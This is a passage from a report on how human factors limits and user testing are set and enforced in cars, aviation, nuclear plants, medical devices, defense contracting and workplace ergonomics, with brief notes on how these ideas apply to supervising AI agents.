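The 15 percent condition exists because an average can hide long glances, but it still allows some of them. A driver who takes eight glances of 0.8 seconds and one of 5 seconds has an average of about 1.3 seconds and a total of 11.4 seconds. Only one of the nine glances, or 11 percent, is too long, so the driver meets all three conditions. At 80 km/h, the car travels about 110 metres during the 5-second glance.

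The main crash evidence for the 2-second figure came from a study that recorded the drivers of 100 cars for about a year. The researchers compared the six seconds around the start of each crash or near-crash with ordinary driving. If drivers had looked away for more than 2 seconds in total during those six seconds, the risk was at least twice as high. This is good evidence because it comes from real traffic, but the study measured total time looking away, while the guideline limits the average length of a glance. A driver who looks away twice for 1.5 seconds within six seconds exceeds the study's threshold but meets the guideline's average. The researchers also had to include near-crashes because crashes were rare.

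The 12-second limit has a weaker connection to crashes. Car manufacturers had earlier proposed manual radio tuning as a benchmark because society already accepted it as something to do while driving. Their own guideline allowed a total of 20 seconds. NHTSA measured people tuning a radio and found that 85 percent looked away for no more than about 12 seconds in total. Requiring a new task to be no worse than radio tuning is reasonable, but it does not show that radio tuning is safe. Woodson and Coburn made much the same criticism of military limits that appeared to come from the controls already on sale.

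The pass rule also leaves a lot to chance. If exactly 85 percent of all drivers can do a task within the limits, there is about an even chance that at least 21 of 24 randomly chosen drivers will do so. If only 70 percent can, the task still passes about 4 percent of the time. A manufacturer that tested many versions of a poor interface could expect one to pass eventually, so such a rule needs a limit on retesting or a larger sample. These calculations apply to a single condition, and meeting all three is harder.

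In its final notice, NHTSA (2013) described the guidelines as "nonbinding, voluntary", so a carmaker that ignores them commits no breach. They covered only built-in equipment, which left an obvious gap because a driver whose car blocks a task can pick up a phone. NHTSA (2016) proposed a second set for portable devices.

### Binding rules on drivers' attention

Binding rules in Europe apply while the car is in use. The car must detect when the driver has looked away or let go of the wheel, and warn them. This avoids the problem of the 24-person sample, because the system monitors the actual driver, but someone still has to choose when it should react.

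UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Countries that apply it use it to approve vehicles for sale. The table gives the warning times in the regulation's original version, as published by EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and includes two other rules for comparison. The figures for the older UN Regulation 79 come from *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

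| Rule | What triggers a warning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, for older steering systems | Hands off the wheel for 15 seconds | Red signal and sound at 30 seconds |
| UN Regulation 171, hands | Hands off for 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road | Sound or vibration within 10 more seconds |
| UN Regulation 171, eyes | Eyes away from the driving task for 5 seconds | Stronger warning within 3 more seconds, then an order to take control within a further 5 |
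| EU distraction-warning rule (Delegated Regulation 2023/2590) | Eyes on a distracting area for 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h | Warning continues or intensifies |

The UN rules set the latest times at which the system may react. The Regulation 171 warnings apply above 10 km/h. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the first stronger warning. A driver who looks away and ignores every warning may therefore travel for 18 seconds, or about 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop.

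The EU rule has covered new car models since July 2024 and all new cars since July 2026. It applies whether or not the car is steering itself, and its 3.5-second limit is stricter than the 5 seconds in Regulation 171.

All these limits are longer than NHTSA's 2 seconds, but they may still be consistent with it, because NHTSA's figure describes what a task should normally demand of a driver. A warning at 2 seconds would sound often, including when nothing was wrong, and drivers might learn to ignore it. Choosing 3.5 or 5 seconds requires balancing missed distractions against unwanted alarms, and crash data alone cannot show how many of each are acceptable.

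The test method matters as much as the number. Under Regulation 171, a driver can count as attentive again after looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds. Without another rule, a driver could read a phone for almost 5 seconds, glance up for 200 milliseconds and start again. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away, but it lets them decide how.

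Eye direction is also an imperfect measure of attention. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), from the UN body that oversees these rules, acknowledges that current systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. A driver who stares ahead while thinking about work would pass the camera's check. A system that checks whether a reviewer has opened an AI agent's request would have the same weakness.

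Amendments have since changed the limits on hands-off driving considerably. Some systems may now omit the request to put hands on the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024), a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. No country applying the regulation objected within six months, so the United Nations (2025) declared the amendments binding from 26 September 2025. For systems that omit the request, the 5-second limit on hands now has little effect, and safety depends more on monitoring the eyes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of another series of amendments.

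China's delegate asked in January 2026 whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. That did not answer the question. UNECE had said the regulation was based on data from a limited number of vehicles, and it required manufacturers to monitor their systems in use so that regulators could revise the rules. This is a sensible way to start under uncertainty, but it works only if regulators examine the results before relaxing the limits.

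### Time for a reactor operator to act

The nuclear industry uses human limits to decide which tasks to assign to people. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard dating from 1984, sets minimum times that designers must allow for operators to respond to an accident. These include time to work out what has happened and then time to carry out the necessary actions. If the plant needs a faster response, designers must automate it.

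Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule allows 10 minutes for diagnosis and 1 minute for each of three switches, or 13 minutes in total. The designer can leave the job to the operators if the job can wait 20 minutes, but has to automate it if it can wait only 8. A skilled crew might finish in 6 minutes, but the rule has to work for a crew that is slow or confused.

Average times from a training simulator would be a poor basis for such a limit. Even if real crews performed the same way, many would take longer than the average. Real crews would probably be slower, because crews in a simulator know something is about to go wrong, while a real accident may come in the middle of a quiet night shift.

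The same comparison of times applies to a worker who supervises an AI agent. If the agent can send a payment in 2 seconds and the worker needs 30 to read and understand it, the agent has to hold the payment until the worker approves it. A faster or larger stop button would not give the worker enough time.

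## When a test with users replaces a numerical limit

Designers can calculate a minimum response time for a reactor operator because they know in advance which switches the operator will need. In a modern cockpit or control room, they often don't know which controls the crew will need, because one knob may do different jobs in different modes, several systems can raise alarms at once, and the crew has to work out what is wrong before deciding what to touch. A regulator could set a numerical limit for every part of such a cockpit and still approve one that confuses pilots.

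The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes several such faults in a guidance document for manufacturers, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The alarms in a cockpit may all follow the same sound design rules but be too numerous. Two pages of one navigation computer may require latitude and longitude in different formats. A traffic display may be legible but sit behind the thrust levers. An inspector who checks one part at a time can miss all of these faults, because each part is acceptable on its own.

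Regulators of complex systems require manufacturers to analyse what users have to do and then to watch representative users doing it. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require this, but they differ on who takes part, what counts as a failure and who judges the result.

### Flight decks

The FAA's guidance explains how to comply with a rule the agency adopted in 2013, section 25.1302 of the US aviation regulations. In the notice that created the rule, also titled *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA observed that even trained and alert crews make errors, and that cockpit design influences how often. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already adopted almost the same rule. In its guidance in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA acknowledges that error-prone designs were sometimes approved because training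 or procedures were supposed to compensate, and says this reasoning is now often inappropriate.

*Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, the current US rule in the online federal regulations (eCFR), contains no numbers. It requires the manufacturer to show that qualified crew members, trained on the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks for its intended functions. Controls and information must be clear, and accessible in a way that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors reasonably expected in service. The rule excludes errors of manual flying skill, recklessness, malice and actions under duress.

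A manufacturer first lists everything the crew uses and the tasks involved, then rates each item by how new and complex it is and how closely it interacts with other systems. If a cursor control is identical to one on an approved aircraft, a written statement of similarity may be enough. For items that need the most scrutiny, EASA generally favours tests built around realistic scenarios. It describes these tests in *CS-25 Amdt 28*, an amendment to its specifications for large aeroplanes.

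In these tests, pilots work through events such as a system failure or an unexpected instruction from air traffic control, usually in a simulator. They have trained on the equipment but do not know which failures are coming. Observers record errors, hesitation and odd strategies, such as using a circuit breaker as a switch, and interview the pilots afterwards. EASA does not accept questionnaires as the only evidence, because pilots are not aware of all their errors.

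A scenario test usually involves three to five crew members, who should represent the aircraft's future users. EASA never accepts a scenario test with only one participant, because individuals differ too much.

The test has no pass mark. For each error, the manufacturer must report its consequences, its possible causes, and whether anyone noticed it and recovered. The manufacturer then proposes to change the design, change the training or procedures, or do nothing. An error the crew caught immediately may need no action, while a long hesitation could justify a redesign. EASA generally considers a single test at the end of development insufficient, because by then the manufacturer has little chance to fix what it finds.

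The aviation authority judges whether the manufacturer has complied. The FAA distinguishes between an "evaluation" and a "test". The manufacturer conducts and reports an evaluation, usually without an official present. An official attends a test, which uses equipment that conforms to the final design. An evaluation can still count as evidence if the FAA agrees to it in advance.

The aircraft manufacturer Cessna warned before the rule took effect that its criteria were highly subjective and would lead to disagreements between authorities. The FAA replied that disagreement came from having no criteria at all, and that the methods would improve with experience. Cessna was at least partly right, because by 2018 CATA, a group of certification authorities, had opened a work item, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), to address authorities interpreting the rule differently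 even though its text and guidance were harmonised.

### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned to human factors after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The feedback requirements that Woodson and Coburn proposed for military controls a year later would have prohibited this design because they required a signal showing what the system had actually done.

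NRC staff now use NUREG-0711 to review an applicant's human factors programme. Its 2012 revision divides the programme into twelve elements. The applicant studies accidents and problems at similar plants, decides which functions to give to people and which to automate, and analyses the resulting tasks. It then designs the displays, procedures and training around those tasks. After the plant opens, its operator has to keep monitoring how staff perform.

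The process still uses numerical limits. Before any crew tests the complete control room, the applicant checks that every task has the alarms, displays and controls it needs, and compares the design with detailed guidelines on matters such as character size and colour. These checks are inexpensive and catch problems such as undersized labels without using simulator time.

The last major test is integrated system validation. Crews who represent the plant's future operators work in a simulator that closely reproduces the control room, with its real procedures and staffing. The scenarios cover normal operation, equipment failures and accidents, and some use the smallest crew the plant will allow. People who helped design the control room should not take part.

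The applicant has to define what counts as failure before the test. Some measures are pass or fail. For example, if the safety analysis requires operators to start a pump within 20 minutes and a crew takes 22, the applicant has to resolve the problem before it can treat the design as validated. Other measures, such as the crew's workload or understanding of the plant's state, help explain the result. A poor score on one of these leads to an investigation and possibly a redesign, but does not by itself fail the control room.

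A validation team independent of the designers runs the test. NRC staff review the plan as well as the results, which makes it harder for an applicant to pass by choosing easy scenarios.

### Medical devices

Aviation and nuclear regulators can assume that users are qualified, but many medical devices go to patients who have had a few minutes of instruction or none. The international standard for designing these devices around their users is IEC 62366-1, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2015 and amended in 2020. For an insulin injector, the standard's process would run roughly as follows.

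1. The manufacturer describes who will use the injector and where. Some users will have poor eyesight or stiff fingers.
2. It identifies errors that could cause harm, such as dialling 40 units instead of 4 or pulling the needle out before the full dose has gone in.
3. It tests early versions with users and corrects the problems. The standard calls this formative evaluation.
4. It tests the final design in the scenarios that matter most for safety. This is summative evaluation.

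In the standard, a "use error" is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. The term is meant to avoid blaming the user. If a patient misreads a dose because the digits are small, that is a use error, and the manufacturer has to consider changing the display.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its expectations for the final test in guidance from 2016. The test concentrates on critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. The manufacturer should recruit at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, so it needs at least 30 if both nurses and patients will use the injector. None of them should work for the manufacturer. Any training should match what real users will receive, and some time should pass between the training and the test because real users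 forget part of what they learn.

The FDA does not set a pass rate here either. The manufacturer has to investigate every use error and close call on a critical task and ask participants what caused them. Under NHTSA's distraction guidelines for cars, by contrast, a dashboard task passes when 21 of 24 drivers meet the limits, whatever happened to the other three. Medical device testing would focus mainly on what went wrong for those three. The manufacturer may have to redesign the device even if only one participant made a dangerous error. It can also argue that it has reduced the risk as far as practicable and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. FDA reviewers decide whether to accept that argument when they examine the application to sell the device.

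### What 15 people can and cannot show

If 15 patients use the injector and none of them makes a dangerous error, the test is still too small to show that such errors are very rare. If each user has a probability p of making the error, the chance that all 15 avoid it is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is about 5 percent when p is 18 percent. A test with no errors therefore rules out error rates above about 18 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, but a rate of 10 or 15 percent remains quite possible.

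To show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the manufacturer needs enough trials without a failure for (0.99)ⁿ to fall below 0.05. The smallest such number is 299. If one person fails, the manufacturer needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim.

The table gives the results for several sample sizes. The second column assumes that nobody fails. The last two columns show how likely a test is to reveal a problem at least once.

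| Participants | Highest failure rate still plausible after a clean test | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 user in 5 | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 1 user in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 5% |
| 15 | 18% | 96% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | Over 99% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | Over 99% | 95% |

A test with 15 people is therefore good at finding common problems. It will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one user in five, and the interviews will often show why it happens. A manufacturer that corrects the fault and tests again with new people can improve a design considerably without knowing its exact failure rate.

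This was also the FDA's reason for choosing 15. Its guidance relies on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people try a piece of software and then drew random groups from them to see how many of the known problems each group had encountered. Groups of 15 found 97 percent of the problems on average, and even the worst group found 90 percent. Groups of five averaged about 85 percent, but the worst found only 55 percent. The known problems were only those that at least one of the 60 people had encountered, so the study provides little evidence about problems too rare for any of them to encounter.

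The figures for aviation look worse. Even if all five pilots in a test handle a failure correctly, the true rate of mishandling could still be as high as 45 percent. No regulator would accept that rate for a dangerous failure, so the test cannot be the main proof that a cockpit is safe. It can contribute to that proof if the manufacturer also has years of experience with similar equipment and a design in which one pilot can catch the other's mistake. When a system is new and a single missed response could cause a crash, the proof depends much more on the test, and five pilots are too few.

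The same arithmetic applies to the hypothetical performance requirement that at least 38 of 40 people use an AI agent's stop control to halt it within five seconds. If exactly 38 succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 15 percent. A buyer who needs a rate below 1 percent would have to pay for a much larger trial or avoid relying on the stop control alone.

These calculations assume that the participants are a random sample of the users and that each trial is independent. Twenty trials with each of 15 people are not 300 independent trials, because someone who misunderstands a button is likely to misunderstand it every time. A larger sample also doesn't correct an unrealistic scenario. If the participants know an alarm is coming, 299 successes show only that people respond well to alarms they expect.

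### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

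Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within about four seconds, using an existing procedure if necessary. This assumption affected the hardware as well as the training. FlightGlobal quotes EASA as explaining that the severity of a failure may depend on the crew's actions, and that the severity rating determines the safety objectives. Because Boeing assumed a quick and correct response, it rated an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify relying on a single sensor.

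Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulation moved the tail surface as MCAS would but did not include the faulty sensor. A false reading from that sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts. The crews in the accidents had several problems to diagnose at once, rather than the single one in the simulator, and some of the alerts pointed to other causes.

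A congressional investigation also found direct evidence against the four-second assumption. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. One test pilot's slow response proves little about the average pilot, but it is a strong reason to run a proper test when a safety argument depends on nearly every pilot responding in time.

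A successful test can also mislead. The day before the first crash, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. If Boeing had tested only that crew, the result would have supported its assumption.

The US version of rule 25.1302 did not apply to the 737 MAX because Boeing applied for approval in 2012, before the rule took effect. It is unclear whether the rule would have prevented the accidents. Testing a realistic scenario with a false sensor reading would probably have exposed the problem, but someone would have had to choose that scenario.

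Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It directed the FAA to require manufacturers that significantly change a large aeroplane to analyse failures across the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act ordered an expert review of the assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers make about pilots. After December 2022, new approvals would also require a modern alerting system that helps crews prioritise warnings. Shortly before that deadline, Congress exempted the two 737 MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

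In 2024, the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on system safety analysis. Under the new guidance, manufacturers may still count on the crew to respond correctly if it has enough time and the task does not demand exceptional skill. This is reasonable, since no aircraft could fly if its designers assumed pilots would never respond correctly. But the manufacturer should bear the burden of proof, and that burden should increase with the harm a wrong or late response would cause.

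Industry guidance has also become more specific about who should take part in tests. An expert committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process after the crashes recommended testing with trained pilots who reflect an aircraft's eventual users. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) responded with *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025). For certification tests, GAMA ranks airline and other operational pilots as the first choice and the manufacturer's development test pilots as the last. Anyone who helped develop the design or the scenarios should not take part. The sample should include both pilots with close to the minimum flying hours and pilots with more than 3,000.

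GAMA recommends three to five complete crews, whereas EASA's text refers to three to five crew members. For an aircraft with two pilots, GAMA's recommendation can double the number of participants, but the number of independent results stays the same if each crew works as a team. GAMA's advice is voluntary, comes from a manufacturers' group, and allows exceptions for cost, confidentiality and availability. A manufacturer could cite all three to justify testing with its own staff, so the authority's approval of the participants is an important safeguard.

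### Extending the tests to AI

Rule 25.1302 already applies to AI installed in a cockpit for the crew to use, because it covers all such equipment. AI makes two of the rule's requirements harder to meet. Equipment must behave predictably, but a system that has learned from data may respond differently to situations that look alike to a pilot. The manufacturer must also anticipate crew errors, which now include accepting a plausible but wrong recommendation. In 2013 the FAA confirmed that the rule does not cover conflicts between installed systems and portable devices, so an AI assistant on a pilot's tablet could be used without this kind of test.

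EASA is writing additional provisions for AI and published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for technical assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers AI that assists people or works cooperatively with them. The public could comment until March 2026. By September EASA had not published its replies, so the provisions were not yet binding. A second proposal is to adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace had reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

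EASA's approach depends on how much the AI does by itself. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a study from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, summarises the levels. At Level 1, the AI supports a person's work. At Level 2A, it carries out tasks at a person's request, and at Level 2B, it can also take the initiative and negotiate. At Level 3A, it runs the operation under human oversight, and at Level 3B, nobody can intervene. The study treats the step from 2A to 2B as the critical one, because a system that takes the initiative is unlike anything in today's civil cockpits.

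The study also proposes 165 human factors requirements and applies them to three prototypes. The first helps a lone pilot through the startle response to a sudden event, which usually disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds, five times as long as Boeing allowed for a complete response to MCAS. The second helps a crew choose a different airport in bad weather. The third is an assistant for air traffic controllers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The design teams found the requirements acceptable and useful, but their approval does not show that the requirements reduce errors by pilots or controllers.

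Ryan describes another system, which helps crews compare options during a flight and was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, promises that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", but the crews of the 737 MAX also had formal authority over their aircraft. A useful test of the system would include cases in which its advice is wrong, because following good advice does not show that a crew can recognise bad advice.

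Nuclear regulators have published only general principles on AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US regulators distinguish systems whose output a person can verify before anyone acts on it from systems that leave too little time for this. When there is too little time, either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must limit the damage if it fails. The regulators state that the document is neither a requirement nor guidance. The FDA issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. According to Henry and Forton (2026), human factors specialists at the consultancy Emergo by UL, it includes extensive recommendations on user interfaces and validation testing.

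All three regimes also have difficulty with AI systems that change after approval. If an update alters a system's advice, or how confidently the system words it, the earlier test may no longer show how users will respond. Repeating a simulator campaign for every update would be very expensive. A regulator could instead require a new test only when an update affects what users see or have to do, but someone would then have to judge which updates qualify.

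EASA extended its technical work to Level 3 in June 2026, when it released a new version of its AI concept paper for ten weeks of consultation. At this level the user may be remote or absent. A test can show whether a remote supervisor notices a fault and intervenes in time. At Level 3B there is no human response to test, so the evidence for safety has to come from the system.

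## What made human factors standards enforceable, and what undid them

A human factors standard is binding only if somebody has the power to refuse the product, fine the company or take it to court. Aircraft manufacturers test their cockpits with pilots because they cannot sell an aircraft until the aviation authority is satisfied. Carmakers can ignore NHTSA's limits on glances away from the road because those limits are voluntary, even though research into human error supports them as well as the cockpit requirements.

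Human factors standards have gained that backing in four main ways.

| Route | Example | Enforcer | Penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation in a contract | MIL-STD-1472 in a weapons contract | The buyer | Rejection of the goods, withheld payment, repair at the supplier's cost | Tailoring before signature, a waiver afterwards |
| Incorporation in a regulation | Web accessibility rule for US state and local governments | The Justice Department and private plaintiffs | Court order to comply, plaintiffs' legal fees | Proof of undue burden or of a fundamental change to the service |
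| Condition of a licence or product approval | Reactor control rooms, flight decks | The regulator that grants approval | No permission to operate or sell | Exemption, or an application that predates the rule |
| General workplace duty | US employers' duty to remove recognised serious hazards | The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Fine and an order to correct the hazard | Proof that nobody recognised the hazard or that no feasible remedy exists |

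An applicant for a licence has to show compliance before it can start, so delay costs the applicant money. A contract term works only if the buyer inspects the goods and complains, and the same will be true of contract clauses on AI. Harmonised standards under European product law are voluntary, but following them makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the law.

The general workplace duty sets no numerical limits. OSHA has to establish that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible remedy was available. An inspector who finds workers lifting loads at three times the NIOSH limit can offer that as evidence, but the employer can contest every point. Such a duty covers new hazards without new legislation, but it requires a separate argument about each workplace.

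### The defense route

In US defense contracts, MIL-STD-46855 sets the human engineering tasks a contractor must carry out, and MIL-STD-1472 sets the design criteria. The Department of Defense describes MIL-STD-46855 as the main document its services use to specify human engineering work. The standard requires contractors to turn their analyses into detailed design features and requires the design to meet the applicable criteria of MIL-STD-1472, so a contract that cites MIL-STD-46855 also brings in those criteria.

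Contractors must also test with representative users, in the real working environment or a realistic simulation, as early as possible and again as the design matures. If only a major study could resolve a problem, the contractor has to tell the buyer and estimate how much performance will suffer if nobody resolves it. This duty prevents contractors from quietly leaving expensive problems alone.

The same requirements cover ready-made products that a contractor builds into a larger system, but they have less force when the military buys a ready-made product by itself. For such purchases, the Department of Defense suggests using the task standard to guide its own staff and making MIL-STD-1472 one of the criteria for choosing between products. A buyer of an existing AI system would be in a similar position, since it can compare the products' stop controls but may have little power to change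 them.

Much depends on the word "applicable". Chaikin summarises the four steps that the 1977 directive prescribed for deciding which requirements enter a contract:

1. Select the documents that might apply to the purchase.
2. Keep only those that clearly do.
3. Impose only the minimum necessary requirements from them.
4. Adjust the remaining requirements to suit the system.

For a portable radio, a purchasing office might start with MIL-STD-1472 and a standard for vehicles, then drop the vehicle standard. It would keep the provisions on knobs, labels and displays and leave out those on stairs and hatches. It might then require wider gaps between the buttons because soldiers will wear thick gloves. The directive also required offices to ask prospective contractors for cheaper substitutes. Contractors often know best which provisions are wasteful, but they gain from fewer obligations, so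 the office needs somebody who can judge their suggestions.

A waiver comes later, when the contractor cannot or does not want to meet a provision already in the contract. The buyer then has to decide whether the departure matters. Chaikin's control, one pound over a 30-pound limit, is an easy case. Harder cases tend to arise late in a project, when the equipment is built and the buyer needs it.

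The U.S. Air Force tried to make tailoring unavoidable. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program for Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Systems* (1986) requires the buyer to select specific tasks and supply certain details for each, to discourage "indiscriminate, blanket applications". This protects contractors from pointless work, but a buyer who gives the subject no thought will probably order too little human engineering, rather than too much as under a blanket citation.

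The missile standard also defines a task as critical if the equipment requires performance close to the limits of human ability and this contributes to a serious result, such as a person being unable to react within the time the system needs. A buyer who adopted that definition for an AI agent would have to find out how quickly a supervisor can respond before deciding which tasks need the closest analysis.

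### What auditors found in weapon programmes

In 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced problems with deployed weapons to decisions made during their design. GAO's *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design* describes a tank hatch too small for a soldier in winter clothing and a handheld missile that startled the person firing it and made the shot miss. Poorly designed displays and controls caused many of the errors that crews made on two Navy aircraft.

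An Army missile standard had included measurements of soldiers in arctic clothing since 1961, so the information needed for the hatch was probably available. In other cases the standards were inadequate. GAO found that most of them dealt only with people's physical characteristics and the immediate fit between person and machine. They gave designers little help with fatigue, stress or the skills of the people who would be assigned to the equipment.

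Testing was weak too. The services' test organisations told GAO that they could often examine human performance only on a "not-to-interfere" basis, meaning they had to work around hardware tests. Early tests usually relied on the contractor's technicians, who were often more skilled than the military staff who would use the equipment. Program managers paid attention to body size but were less interested in perception, workload or performance under stress.

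Two studies that GAO reviewed, one by the Department of Defense and one by a contractor, attributed at least half of major system failures to human error. This figure is unreliable because failure reports listed human error only when a person was clearly the cause, and GAO accepted that the data could not support an accurate estimate. The Department of Defense still agreed with GAO's findings and recommendations.

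Four years later, GAO looked at the Army office that judged whether human factors analyses were adequate. The office had issued no detailed instructions for judging them, so each staff officer chose a method. These officers prepared the advice for the reviews where senior managers decided whether a weapon should move to its next phase. An Army contractor could therefore deliver every analysis its contract required without anyone applying a consistent test of the work's quality.

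In these audits, GAO looked for the causes of known problems. It did not count how many provisions of MIL-STD-1472 each weapon met, so the audits do not give a compliance rate.

### The 1994 reform

By the 1990s the Pentagon's leaders thought that military standards of every kind were raising prices and keeping out commercial technology. According to GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994), the department had been trying for more than 20 years to reduce its reliance on them, with modest success. One obstacle was that program managers were safe if they cited an approved military standard, but would be blamed if they got permission to use something else and it failed.

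William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, reversed this in June 1994. Under the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), managers had to describe the performance they wanted and leave the design to the supplier. If that was impractical, they had to use a non-government standard. Waivers had previously released projects from military standards, but managers now needed one to use a military standard, which was allowed only as a last resort.

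Perry also limited how far obligations could spread from one document to another. Suppose a contract cites a specification for a radio, the specification cites MIL-STD-1472, and MIL-STD-1472 cites a document on measuring noise. During production, the radio specification and MIL-STD-1472 would bind the contractor, but the noise document would be guidance unless the contract cited it directly. This spared suppliers from searching through long chains of references, but a buyer who forgot to cite the noise document could not require its test method.

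The reform affected the two human engineering standards differently. Reviewers decided that the human engineering documents were still important, and the Department of Defense (1996) reissued MIL-STD-1472 as a "design criteria standard". The contractor's tasks lost their binding status. They had been in a specification, the Department of Defense's *MIL-H-46855 Rev. B* (1979), and later in a standard, but by the end of the decade they were in a handbook, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Program* (1999). A buyer who wanted a task analysis or a user test then had to write it into the contract.

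The reform favoured performance over design detail, yet oddly the document full of dimensions remained a standard, while the one that required contractors to study and test human performance became advice. This was probably because Perry had singled out standards on how contractors manage their work, and the second document resembled one of those.

The Pentagon dropped the general waiver requirement in 2005, and the Department of Defense (2011) turned the task handbook back into a standard in May 2011. Other documents stayed cancelled, and the Defense Standardization Program's *Military Standards and Specifications Requiring Defense Standardization Council Approval* (2011) lists those that nobody could revive without the consent of a senior council. A contract may still cite a cancelled document, and the Defense Standardization Program accepts that this is sometimes the only technically sound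 choice. The document is then binding only because the buyer and supplier have agreed to it.

### The ergonomics rule

OSHA tried to make ergonomics a legal duty for most American employers, which no purchasing office could do. It targeted musculoskeletal disorders, such as carpal tunnel syndrome and low back pain, which are injuries to muscles, nerves, tendons and joints. Employers in general industry reported nearly 600,000 cases a year serious enough to cause time off work, according to the official summary reprinted in Water Online's *What you need to know about 29 CFR Part 1910 Ergonomics Program* (2000).

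OSHA spent eight years preparing the rule. GAO's *Department of Labor, Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2000) records a first request for information in August 1992, meetings with 400 interested parties in 1998 and a formal proposal in November 1999. At the hearings that followed, 714 witnesses testified, filling 18,337 pages of transcript, and the public sent more than 6,100 comments. GAO concluded that OSHA had complied with the required procedures.

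OSHA published the final rule on 14 November 2000. It covered about 6.1 million employers and 102 million employees, and mostly required employers to follow a process. An employer's main duties began when a worker reported a qualifying injury and the job exceeded a screening level, such as lifting more than 75 pounds at once or using a keyboard steadily for more than four hours a day. The employer then had to analyse the job and reduce the hazard, and could use methods such as the NIOSH lifting equation. If only a few workers had been hurt, the employer could make a quick fix instead of setting up a full programme.

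Under the rule, injured workers on lighter duties would also have kept their full earnings for up to 90 days, and those unable to work would have received 90 percent. State workers' compensation schemes generally paid less, so many employers saw this as a federal takeover of a state system. vLex's *Ergonomics Debate Heats Up Again* describes the conflict with workers' compensation as a major cause of the rule's downfall.

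OSHA estimated that the rule would cost employers $4.5 billion a year, or about $44 for each employee covered, and bring $9.1 billion a year in benefits. It expected the rule to prevent 4.6 million disorders in ten years. Cases that workers would never have reported, a seemingly weak basis for a benefit estimate, made up half of these disorders but only about a fifth of the benefits, because OSHA valued an unreported case at $7,000 and a reported one at $27,000. The rule would have broken even with half the predicted benefits.

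The main dispute was over the rule's cost. Some business groups expected it to cost more than $100 billion a year, over 20 times OSHA's figure. If they were right, no plausible correction to the estimated benefits could have justified the rule. The two cost estimates were hard to reconcile because the rule's duties were open-ended, and the cost depended on how many jobs employers would have to change and how much. ASSP, a professional society for safety specialists, published an article whose author thought that even ergonomists and OSHA's own inspectors might have trouble applying the rule. OSHA had made concessions to small firms, such as excusing those with fewer than 11 employees from keeping records.

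Critics doubted that work caused many of these disorders, because back pain is also common among people with easy jobs. The parcel company UPS submitted evidence from Dr Hadler, who argued that if harm does not rise steadily with exposure, something else must be affecting the results. In the Federal Register's *Ergonomics Program* (2000), OSHA replied that he had offered no evidence for this claim.

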